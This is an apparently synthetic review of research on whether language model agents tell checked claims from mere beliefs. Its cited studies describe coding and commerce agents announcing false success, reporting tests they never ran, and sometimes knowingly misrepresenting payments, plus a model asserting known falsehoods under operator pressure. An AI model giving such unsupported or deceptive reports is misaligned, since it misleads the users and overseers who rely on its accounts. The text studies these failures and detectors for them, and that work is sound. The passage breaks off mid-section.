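# Can language model agents distinguish having checked something from merely believing it?

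## Checked, believed and confident: what has to be told apart

A language model agent is a program that lets a language model work on a task through tools. The model issues a command, the output comes back as text, and the model decides what to do next. Coding agents edit files, run tests and then report their work to the user. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so this report often becomes their main source on what the agent changed and established. Some statements in the report are based on something the agent observed, such as the output of a test, while others are based only on what the model expects to be true, and both kinds can be worded in the same way.

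Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that confuses days and months. The agent edits two files and ends its report with "The tests pass." Any of four different sequences of events could have led the agent to write that sentence.

- A fresh run: the agent ran the tests after its last edit, and they passed.
- A stale run: the agent ran the tests, saw them pass, then renamed a variable and did not run them again.
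- A prediction: the agent never ran the tests. It read the new code and reasoned that they would pass.
- An inherited line: a summary of an earlier session contained the words "tests pass", and the agent repeated them.

The user reads the same three words each time, and the tests may pass in every case. An outside observer can often tell the cases apart by reading the command log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compares agents' final messages with their logs and counts, among other things, runs in which the agent claims passing tests without having run any. This comparison does not show whether the model, when it writes the sentence, draws on anything that differs between the fresh run and the prediction.

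### Checks, beliefs and supported claims

A check is an act that obtains new evidence bearing on a claim, such as running a test, opening a file or looking up a record. Rethinking evidence the agent already has is not a check, however carefully it is done. An agent believes a claim if it treats the claim as true in what it writes and does, whether or not it has checked. A claim is supported if the evidence the agent has seen is enough to establish it.

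The fresh run supports the claim. The stale run was a real check, but the code has changed since. When Yang and colleagues compare reports with records, they count a check only for the same target, conditions and state, and they allow for changes made in between. The prediction rests on reading the code, which is a check on what the code contains. That may be enough for an edit to a comment, but it seldom establishes what happens when the code runs. The inherited line has as much support as the earlier session's evidence gives it, provided nobody has changed the code since.

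A claim can be true and still unsupported. If an agent predicts that the tests will pass and they do, the prediction was correct, but the agent could not vouch for that when it made the prediction. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), 64 cases called for evidence, and in 21 of them the model presented an unsupported answer as established. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident. The pattern also appears outside software. In *EviDial* (2026), three models each made 87 predictions about depression and agreed on 42 correct ones. Only 8 of the 42 had sufficient evidence for the predicted label, and in 6 the evidence was sufficient for the opposite label.

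A checked claim can also be false. In the stale run, renaming the variable may have broken something. Even in the fresh run, a test that depends on the clock can pass at noon and fail at midnight. A passing test may also establish less than the user assumes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 29.6% of plausible patches on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, behaved differently from the developers' own fixes.

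Some actions look like checks but produce no evidence. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied a project whose instruction file told agents to run the tests in a folder that had since moved. The command found no tests, but the shell still reported success because the agents passed the command's output through a second program. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its fix ran no tests.

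This does not count as a check under the philosopher Guido Melchior's account in *Précis on Knowing and Checking* (2022). He requires that a person deliberately use a method to find out whether something is true, that the method accurately indicate that it is, and that the method would not have indicated this had it been false. He calls the last condition sensitivity. The shell's success code fails it because the shell would have returned the same code whether or not the fix worked. A check that a wrong answer could also pass, which *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) calls a proxy, has a weaker version of the same fault.

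As Melchior uses the phrase "checked that", one can have checked that the tests pass only if they do pass, though one can check whether they pass and get a wrong result. A check defined only as an act that obtains evidence carries no such guarantee of truth. Melchior also does not think that knowledge requires checking, a point that *Checking and Inquiry*, a discussion of his book, takes up. The agent that predicted the result may therefore know that the tests pass. Its fault, if it has one, is letting the user think it ran them.

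### Four things a signal might track

A researcher might find a number, computed from the model's internal state, that is high in the fresh run and low in the prediction. That number could reflect whether the model checked the claim, but it could just as well reflect whether the claim is true, how confident the model is in it, or where the claim came from.

A model can be confident and wrong. It is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. A model can be well calibrated without checking anything, if it correctly estimates how often its guesses succeed. "Confidence" also refers to several different quantities. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, took different measures of confidence from the same conversations. After one further message from the user, the calibration error fell for the model's stated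 confidence, rose for the likelihood of the words in its answer, and stayed the same for the probability it gave to "true" when asked to judge its own answer.

Where a claim came from and whether the agent checked it are more closely related, but they can also differ. An agent might run the tests early in a long session, lose track of the result, and later write "the tests pass" because the code looks right. The agent did run a check, but it based the claim on inference. Psychologists call the human counterpart, judging where a memory came from, source monitoring. For agents, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses a scheme from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy to sort claims into direct tool output, inference from tool output, outside sources and several other kinds. These categories are more informative than "verified" and "unverified" alone.

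In ordinary records of agents at work, checking, truth, confidence and wording tend to vary together. An agent that runs the tests will usually repair what fails before it reports, so its checked claims are more often true. Running the tests also gives it better grounds for confidence, though it may become more confident than the results justify. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically increase overconfidence, and suggests that agents treat the search itself as due diligence even when the results are poor. Agents also word their claims differently, writing "all 14 tests pass" after a run and "the tests should pass" without one. A classifier can pick up differences in wording even when it is trained to detect truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth classifiers in a model's early layers mostly pick up whether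 a sentence is affirmative or negated.

### The comparison that would separate them

An experimenter can break these correlations by crossing truth with checking and keeping the agent's final sentence the same, word for word.

| | The tests pass on the final code | The tests fail on the final code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran them on the final code | A: ordinary success | C: the test program misreported a failure as a pass |
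| The agent did not run them | B: correct prediction | D: mistaken prediction |

A signal for truth should be higher in cell B, where claims are true but unchecked, than in cell C, where they are checked but false. A signal for checking should show the reverse. Confidence needs a separate control, because a misreported pass will make the model as sure as a real one. The experimenter could compare only claims that the model holds with equal confidence. To separate checking from source, the experimenter could present the words "14 passed" once as the output of the agent's own command and once in someone else's summary.

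Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran a comparison of this shape on a neighbouring pair of variables: whether an answer is correct, and whether the model judges it to be correct. Lu's method carries over directly. Let A, B, C and D stand for the average internal state in each cell of the table. The direction associated with checking is then

½ [(A − B) + (C − D)].

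Each bracket compares claims that are equally true, so truth does not contribute to the difference. The direction associated with truth is ½ [(A − C) + (B − D)]. Adding this to the checking direction gives A − D, the contrast in ordinary data between claims that are checked and true and claims that are unchecked and false.

Lu's results show that such a contrast can mislead. Four models answered mathematics and film questions and then judged their own answers. Lu fitted a direction on one subject, using only labels for correct and wrong, and applied it to the other. In all eight combinations of model and transfer (mathematics to film or film to mathematics), the direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected in 57% to 87% of pairs, averaged over the middle and later layers. Although the labels recorded correctness, the ranking more often followed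 the model's judgment of its own answers. A detector trained on the label "checked" could go wrong in the same way, and data without cells B and C would not reveal the error.

### Where an agent could keep the information

A model's parameters are numbers learned in training, and they normally stay fixed while the agent works. They can hold general knowledge, such as that renaming a variable rarely breaks a test, but not a record of a test the agent ran ten minutes ago. That record is mainly in the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. This text includes the agent's commands and their outputs.

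The model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of one) in this text at each layer of the network. It also computes a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and uses the values whose keys match. This step is called attention. The KV cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

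The parameters and the text determine both the hidden states and the cache. These can make a fact easier to use, but they generally cannot recover information that is no longer in the text. An exception is when the surrounding program deletes old text but keeps the cached vectors of later tokens, which retain some influence from the deleted part. A fresh session that starts from the summary "tests pass" cannot tell whether anyone ran the tests.

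Such losses are routine. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) notes that the standard prompt formats of the open models Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 drop the model's earlier reasoning and keep only its replies. An agent could reason that it has not run the tests but that they should pass, then reply "the tests pass". At the next turn, it would have only that reply to go on.

Notes that survive can go out of date. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, an agent had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone while background events changed the locks. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before an announced change locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when its notes were in the prompt and in 10 when they were not.

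### Probes, and the text they have to beat

Researchers usually look for a signal in hidden states by training a simple classifier on them, called a linear probe. The probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state at some layer, W and b are the weights and offset learned in training, and g turns the result into a prediction.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, if a probe for checking gives three checked claims the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unchecked claims 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs to compare. The checked claim scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A result far below 0.5 is also informative. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B about locks whose last written value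 was out of date, the AUROC was 0.28, because the model's answers favoured the old value. It was 0.99 for values that were still current.

Psychologists commonly use two related measures. d′ is the distance between the average scores of two groups, in units of their shared standard deviation. The Goodman-Kruskal gamma is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the sum of the two. For the five scores above, it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

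A high AUROC for checking would be unsurprising and would mean little by itself. Only the transcript of the fresh run contains a test command and its output, so a program could distinguish it from the transcript of the prediction by searching for the command's name, with no access to the model. The probe therefore has to beat a classifier that uses only the text.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applies this rule strictly, counting a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats the best of several text-based classifiers by more than the noise. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for correct answers beat the best text classifier by about 3 percentage points at most, while a probe for whether the model was about to refuse or make something up beat it by 7.4. Small gains are suspect in any case, because Kazei picks the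 best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four text classifiers for the comparison.

In other comparisons, probes have only sometimes clearly outperformed text classifiers. Mouseli and Moayedi's probes recovered the state of the locks in Qwen3-8B with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, against 0.77 for a classifier built on word frequencies. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), simple word-count methods did about as well as probes at detecting malicious prompts. Probes did clearly better in *Structured but Silent* (2026), which used them to classify requests by the capabilities they call for. On requests with misleading wording, a probe of Llama 3.1 8B got every part of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the best text classifier.

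Wording can also mislead about checking. A fresh run, where the test follows the edit, can contain the same words as a stale run, where the test comes first. A classifier that only counts words cannot tell them apart, so the baselines should include one that also uses word order. If the probe still does better, the model has computed something from its transcript that the simpler classifiers missed.

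### From present to used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions "leftover" information that later computation never uses. A model can also fail to act on information stated directly in its context. When Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of the locks right before the command, Qwen3-8B's answers about the locks became perfect, yet 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file still broke the rule.

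Researchers test for use by intervening on a model's internal states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method in which they save internal states from one run, copy some of them into a run on a different input, and observe what happens to the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a prompt about the Eiffel Tower leads the model to "Paris" and one about the Colosseum leads it to "Rome". If copying a single internal state from the Eiffel Tower run shifts the Colosseum run toward "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference. To study checking, an experimenter would copy states from a case where the agent has just run the tests into one where it has only predicted their result, and see whether it becomes less likely to run them.

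The size of the effect can be measured as the change the patch produces divided by the full difference between the two runs. Zero means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the full difference. Mouseli and Moayedi found that the model's answer about a lock and its decision to move the file depended on different parts of the prompt. An agent's report that it checked and its decision whether to check again might likewise depend on different states.

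Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to push its behaviour one way. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that the direction a probe finds is often a poor choice for this vector. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. If steering along a probe's direction for "checked" leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, the model may still be using the information along another direction.

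## What coding agents tell users they have checked

Researchers can measure how often agents' reports go beyond their evidence by comparing each report with a log of what the agent did, without looking inside the model. Sometimes the agent's list of tools is enough to refute a false claim. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code that it had no way of running. Coding agents now usually can run the code, and their false claims are harder to spot because they are mixed in with real work.

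*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, counting a problem only when the developer corrected the agent or objected. Yang and colleagues started from the 1,221 annotations in its "inaccurate self-reporting" category and went back to the original conversations. These come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions in public code repositories whose developers had agreed to log them.

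### What the false claims were about

Yang and colleagues kept a case if the user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each claim with the user's request and with the commands and outputs before it. This gave them 395 claims. They could not determine from the records what state the work had been in for 56 of these, and they sorted the other 339 into four categories.

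| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done", but it had pushed its work to a different repository from the one the user's pull request tracked. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files. The directory listing showed ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent named one audio component as the cause of a silent player, though nothing it had observed isolated that component. |
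| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent said a fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. |

(A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other developers review before merging it. Some claims fall into two categories, so the counts add up to more than 339.)

Few of these misstatements involve invented actions. Only 13 claims misstate whether or when an action took place or what it changed, and another 21 misreport the outcome of a check. Much more often, the agent did real work but overstated what it had achieved. In 110 claims, it said the work was complete or correct when a required part was missing or still faulty. In 56, it treated an edit or a limited test as proof of some further effect. For example, one agent tested a rebuilt plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19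 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

Twelve claims relied on evidence from another version of the work, as with the stale test run described earlier. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it was for an older version, and the new one had not started yet.

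### The database that stayed empty

Yang and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables when the server started, and wrote: "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server, got the same errors, and objected. The agent then looked at the routine again. The routine processed the table-creating commands in chunks and discarded every chunk because each began with a comment.

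The agent had made the edit it described. It inferred from the presence of the calls that the tables would exist, but reported this as if it had observed it. It could have checked by starting the server and querying one of the tables, and the user did most of that check by restarting. A closer reading of the routine would also have shown that the claim was wrong, but the agent found the fault only when it went back to look after writing its report.

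### Contradicted claims and claims that go too far

Yang and colleagues separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that are broader or more certain than the evidence allows. The evidence contradicts the to-do count, since the directory started with six files, the agent added four, and the listing showed ten.

One agent claimed too much after running Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting. The agent filtered Biome's output to keep only lines containing "Checked", which left the number of files checked and the words "No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." But Biome can print the same line alongside error messages, which the filter would have removed, so the records at that point did not show whether the code was clean. A later run found a formatting error. Even if that run had found nothing, the agent would have had no better grounds for its claim.

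This second kind of claim is closer to whether a model distinguishes checking from believing, because the agent can make it without getting any observed fact wrong. It is also harder to count. Yang and colleagues did not mark a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. In one report, the agent said an installation command had generated a certain file. It had not looked for the file afterwards, but the command normally creates one, and the annotators accepted the claim. The study's counts therefore leave out many statements that an agent reasonably inferred but never checked.

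Cases that begin with a complaint can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, leaving 435 reports within the study's scope. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%), and three or more in 57. They did not count unresolved claims as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working in public repositories, so the share could be different inside companies.

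### Announcing success when the task has failed

A simpler method compares the agent's announcement that the task is done with a program's check of the final state, and it works for far more runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) applied it to 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent says it has completed a task but hasn't, such as telling a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database contains no refund. False successes made up 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, or about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

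False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of things. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but Advani leaves this as a hypothesis because only one domain allowed such checks and it contained just 15 false successes.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani found that they wrote "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). The agents ran on old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they write "success" whenever they finish, whatever has happened, so their reports aren't evidence of what the model has or hasn't checked.

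False success depends on whether a claim is true, not on whether the agent had evidence for it, so it leaves out an agent that reported success without checking and happened to be right. Yang and colleagues' comparison of claims with records can catch that agent, but only if its claim clearly goes beyond what the records show.

Advani also used other language models to judge whether the runs had succeeded. On tau2-bench, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to count a task as finished when the agent's closing language was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, so a probe for false success would have to score higher than that.

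### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes the company's own tests of the models. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, highlights its finding that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work at a rate of 4.6%, against 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. A change that large suggests that developers can greatly reduce false reports, but it does not show whether the newer model keeps better track of what it has checked or has learned to word its summaries more carefully. The 4.6% is not comparable with Yang and colleagues' 37%, which is the share of everyday reports containing any unfaithful claim.

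Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the current versions, says that testers found them clearer communicators than earlier ones. This does not show that their claims are better supported.

Newer models have not improved on every measure of honesty. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed operators' instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

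### False claims about past payments

Agents sometimes make false claims even when they have a record they could consult. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years in which language models ran competing vending-machine businesses. The agents could send one another money and goods, and the simulator logged each event, so a program could compare many of the claims in the emails with what had happened. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a label that covers threats, manipulation and price-fixing as well as false claims. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained a false factual claim.

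Of the false claims, 84.5% were about past actions, with 137 about payments and 70 about product transfers. The agents could have checked every payment claim with a banking tool that listed recent transactions. They had all read that list before, and in 73% of cases within the preceding simulated day. Neither a missing tool nor a failure to ever look at the list explains these errors.

No tool could verify the claims about transfers, because the inventory tools showed what an agent had in stock but not how it had got there. Agents still read the inventory immediately before 51.4% of their false transfer claims, compared with only 15.9% of their true ones. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the agents misread current stock as evidence of a past transfer, or were unsure and looked without finding an answer.

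Of the 755 emails with at least one claim that a tool could have settled, only 20.5% came immediately after a relevant check. Claims made right after a relevant check were false more often than the rest (44.1% versus 29.1%). This difference was no longer statistically clear once Li and colleagues adjusted for the type of claim and the model, and they suspect that agents check more in complicated situations, where mistakes are more likely anyway. Still, a tool call just before a claim was not a good reason to trust the claim in these emails.

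### Four explanations

Suppose again that an agent edits two files, runs nothing and writes "The tests pass." At least four explanations fit.

The model may not internally distinguish what it has checked from what it has only inferred. After reasoning that the tests would pass, it may represent "the tests pass" in the same way as it would after seeing the output. In that case, it could not write a better report without looking again.

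Alternatively, the agent's hidden states may differ between a test it ran and one whose result it only predicted, without that difference affecting what it reports. A similar gap appeared in the locked-file experiment described earlier, where the model could answer questions about the locks and still break the rule.

A third possibility is that training taught the model a style of ending tasks with a confident account of finished work, whatever came before. Yang and colleagues cite a suggestion in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that current training rewards may favour responses that sound complete. They also mention Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what tools will return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate. Judges like those Advani tested would reward the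 same habit in a work report.

The last explanation is that the model internally represents the tests as not run but deliberately leads the user to believe they were. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this in summaries of the agents' reasoning. Among emails with false factual claims, their main judge model found explicit intent to mislead in none of 131 cases, while two other judge models found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. The main judge did find 69 emails that had looked innocent but whose reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation, so these models can mislead on purpose. Few of the false claims showed any sign of such intent, though a summary can omit the reasoning that would have revealed it.

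These explanations can overlap. A model might be able to tell what it has checked from what it merely believes, but ignore the difference because training rewarded a style that leaves it out. The explanations still call for different remedies. Rewarding honest reports could correct a bad style, but it can't give a model information that it lacks. A model that can't tell the difference needs to check again or keep better records.

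### Why the transcript cannot decide

The transcript can be identical in all four cases, with the same edits, no test run and the same final sentence. Written reasoning is of limited help in telling them apart. Advani examined the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking in runs that ended in false success and found that the model argued why the action should have worked, then declared it done. A model that could not tell inference from observation might write that, but so might one that had learned to justify the ending it was already going to write.

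An agent's admission that it made a false claim is no more decisive. The agent may have internally represented the claim as unchecked all along, or it may have just discovered the problem, as in the database case. It may also have learned to concede when users object.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the agents were incapable of doing what they said. Agents kept 56.9% of their promises to transfer money or goods in misaligned emails and 31.5% of those in neutral ones. This is good evidence that the agents could follow through. It has less bearing on false claims about the past, because making a planned transfer and remembering whether an earlier one took place are different abilities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, for the false claims about product transfers, poor memory and misrepresentation look the same from outside.

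Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the records whether an agent made a mistake in its work or in its report. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, looked for ten code fixes that an agent on their own platform had announced, and could not confirm four of them in the files it named. Two of the four fixes were in a different file, and they could not tell from the code whether the agent had edited the wrong file or edited the right one and reported the wrong name. The study is tiny, and they could not reproduce one of the four failures, but the ambiguity would remain in a larger study.

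Separating the explanations requires experiments as well as reading. An experimenter could ask the model directly whether it ran the tests after its last edit. A correct answer would show that the information was available to the model even though its report didn't reflect it. The experimenter could also give the model an easy way to check and see whether it does so, or compare and alter its hidden states in matched runs.

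### Comparing the report with the log

A developer can decide whether to merge a change without knowing which explanation is right, as long as they know which claims the records support. Software can help identify those claims.

Yang and colleagues built a detector called FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra. It reads the report and everything the agent did before writing it, picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the records and returns a verdict with the evidence quoted. It doesn't see the user's later complaints. Its instructions draw on the four categories, so it checks, for example, whether a test result belongs to the version the report describes. For comparison, they asked the same model only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

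FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the main measure, compared with 80.42% for the single question. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. For unfaithful claims, F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the detector finds. Most of the gain came from recall on unfaithful claims, which rose from 59.71% to 86.98%. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the single question missed.

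The test covered 2,356 claims. The published rates imply that about 480 were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed roughly 63 of these and raised about 42 false alarms. One false alarm concerned the installation command mentioned earlier, for which the detector required confirmation that the file existed. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors, and that an agent trained to pass the detector might learn to evade it.

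A detector like this relies on the log being accurate, which is a problem if the agent can write to the log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* proposes signed records instead. The model requests a tool call, and a separate program carries it out and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, digital fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and a few extracted facts. The program signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never has, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that did not happen.

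When the model answers, it labels each claim with a source and names the receipt it relies on. If an email search returned three messages, "Alice sent you 3 emails" is an observation, and the software compares the number with the receipt. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, and the software checks only that there were emails from Alice to infer it from. A claim with no evidence from any tool is labeled "ungrounded", though it may still be true. In the paper's test, 71.2% of ungrounded claims were correct, compared with 98.7% of claims in responses that the system rated fully verified.

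The paper's author inserted errors into 1,200 responses and tested the system on these and 600 clean ones. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 82.3% of inferences presented as observations. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91% with 4% false alarms. But the six kinds of error were equally common and their separate detection rates average 87%, which does not match the overall figure. Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. None of the inserted errors resembles the most common kind in Yang and colleagues' cases, in which the agent overstates what a real result shows.

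Receipts can prove that a test ran and what it returned, without access to the model's internal state, but not that it was the right test. The plugin test that finished in 19 milliseconds would have produced a valid receipt. So would a test run that a later edit had made out of date, because the software compares counts and facts but does not check what the agent changed afterwards. A tool that returns wrong data also produces a valid receipt.

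A receipt also doesn't show that the model relied on the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, separates evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. A tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it. The trading agents that read their inventory before making false claims about transfers would have had genuine receipts for those reads.

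Another weakness of the labels is that the model assigns them. The software can detect an invented receipt or a wrong count by itself, but it relies partly on the model's labels to separate inferences from observations. Claude supplied labels about 92% of the time, and open models 85%. If a model cannot distinguish what it observed from what it inferred, its labels will be wrong in the same places as its reports.

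## When models answer without making an available check

One way to learn more than the transcript shows is to give a model a single easy check, make the right answer depend on it, and see whether the model makes the check. *Why Didn't It Check?*, by the independent researcher Justin Bronder, does this with small artificial tables.

### One missing value

Each table lists five candidates, and the model has to decide whether exactly one of them qualifies. One value that matters to the answer is missing and labeled NOT_SUPPLIED, which the prompt defines as unknown, not false. The model must not assume anything unstated. The prompt also gives the missing value's location and a tool call that would reveal it. The model may make this call once before answering either that a named candidate is "established" or that the answer is "not established".

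In one case, a candidate needed YES in three fields to qualify. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and her third value was missing. Lucas was the only qualifying candidate if that value was NO, but if it was YES, both qualified and the right answer was "not established". The open model Qwen3-32B worked this out in its reasoning, then reasoned that it should not count Emma because it could not confirm her. It answered that Lucas was established without making the available call to check Emma's missing value. It had been given the rule about unknown values, but treated the unknown as a NO anyway.

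Bronder's program can flag this answer without knowing Emma's real value or using the model's confidence or hidden states. It tries each allowed value in place of the missing one and works out the correct answer each time. If the correct answers differ, the model needed the evidence, and any "established" answer given without it is unsupported. Here the correct answer is "Lucas" if Emma's value is NO and "not established" if it is YES, so the program flags the claim about Lucas.

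Each prompt also has two hidden completions, one in which the missing value makes the model's answer right and one in which it makes the same answer wrong. The model sees the same text in both, so it cannot tell which one applies. An unsupported claim is therefore a lucky guess in one completion and an error in the other, which prevents lucky guesses from being counted as knowledge. In the 64 cases described earlier, a program fetched the missing value whenever the rule flagged an answer. This evidence corrected every wrong answer and supported the lucky ones, which stayed the same.

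### How often models skipped the check

In the main experiment, Bronder ran 256 prompts twice each, with different random seeds. Qwen3-32B called the tool in 469 of its 512 first responses and answered without calling it in 39. Of those 39 answers, 33 (6.4% of all first responses) were unsupported claims. They came from 31 prompts, 29 of which produced an unsupported claim with only one of the two seeds. Whether the model skipped the check therefore depended largely on random variation between runs of the same prompt.

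Google's Gemma 4 called the tool all 512 times and made no unsupported claims. It may have called the tool because the table lacked a value it needed, or it may call any tool it is offered. Bronder did not test Gemma on tables with nothing missing, which would distinguish these explanations. He also ran it with the sampling settings recommended for Qwen. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 5 had a tool for verifying an assignment. Claude used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly each time.

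Stronger models do skip checks when the task is less tidy. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent setups built on five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to establish certain facts before taking an action such as issuing a refund. As in Bronder's rule, a correct outcome was not enough. For example, reading the amount of one charge did not establish the amount of another, even if the two were equal. In tasks with a single action, when agents acted, they did so before they had all the required evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of runs, depending on the setup. When they did have it, nine of the ten setups completed the action correctly at least 93% of the time, so the agents' trouble was mostly in getting the evidence.

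### Replaying the 33 claims

For each of Qwen's 33 unsupported claims, Bronder then rebuilt the exact text of the conversation up to that point and continued it with three different tool replies. The replies differed only in one character, a code whose meaning the prompt had already explained.

| Content of the tool reply | Changed to "not established" | Kept the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| A value that disqualified the answer | 33 | 0 |
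| A value that supported the answer | 0 | 33 |
| No value | 0 | 33 |

The codes A, B and C swapped meanings between prompts, so the model could not have produced this pattern by retracting whenever it saw a particular letter. Its answers changed in response to the content of the evidence, not to an extra turn that only looked like a check.

The last row is the most informative about whether the model keeps track of its evidence. The check had returned an empty reply, yet the model still called its answer established. A model that used a record of which claims it had evidence for should have withdrawn the answer. A model that had assumed the missing value was NO, and revised this only when told otherwise, would produce all three rows. So would a model whose hidden states marked the value as unknown but which did not use that information when answering. Bronder did not examine hidden states,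 so the replays cannot show which of these two explanations is right.

Bronder, the study's only author, tested two models on a local machine with two kinds of artificial table. In every correction, the model withdrew a claim, and Bronder did not test whether evidence would move a model from "not established" to a positive answer. Evidence had weaker effects in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), in which researchers reversed the data behind the answers to scientific questions. Agents followed the new data in only 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. When the researchers withdrew the data instead, agents often reported that what remained did not support an answer, then gave the original answer anyway.

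### Tool outputs that hide their limits

Bronder's tables label the gap in the evidence, but an agent at work more often gets a result that looks complete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive. When 4,772 documents matched a search for documents from 1920, the tool returned 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool searched only the first million characters of a text, but when it found no match, its output read "Searched the FULL text".

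Jeffries wrote two versions of the output for each of 40 cases, one that stated the limits of the result and one that left them out. Jeffries also listed in advance the claims that each result could not justify. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered a question from one version and could not search again. The agents' rates below come from 32 of the cases, with 120 answers in each cell.

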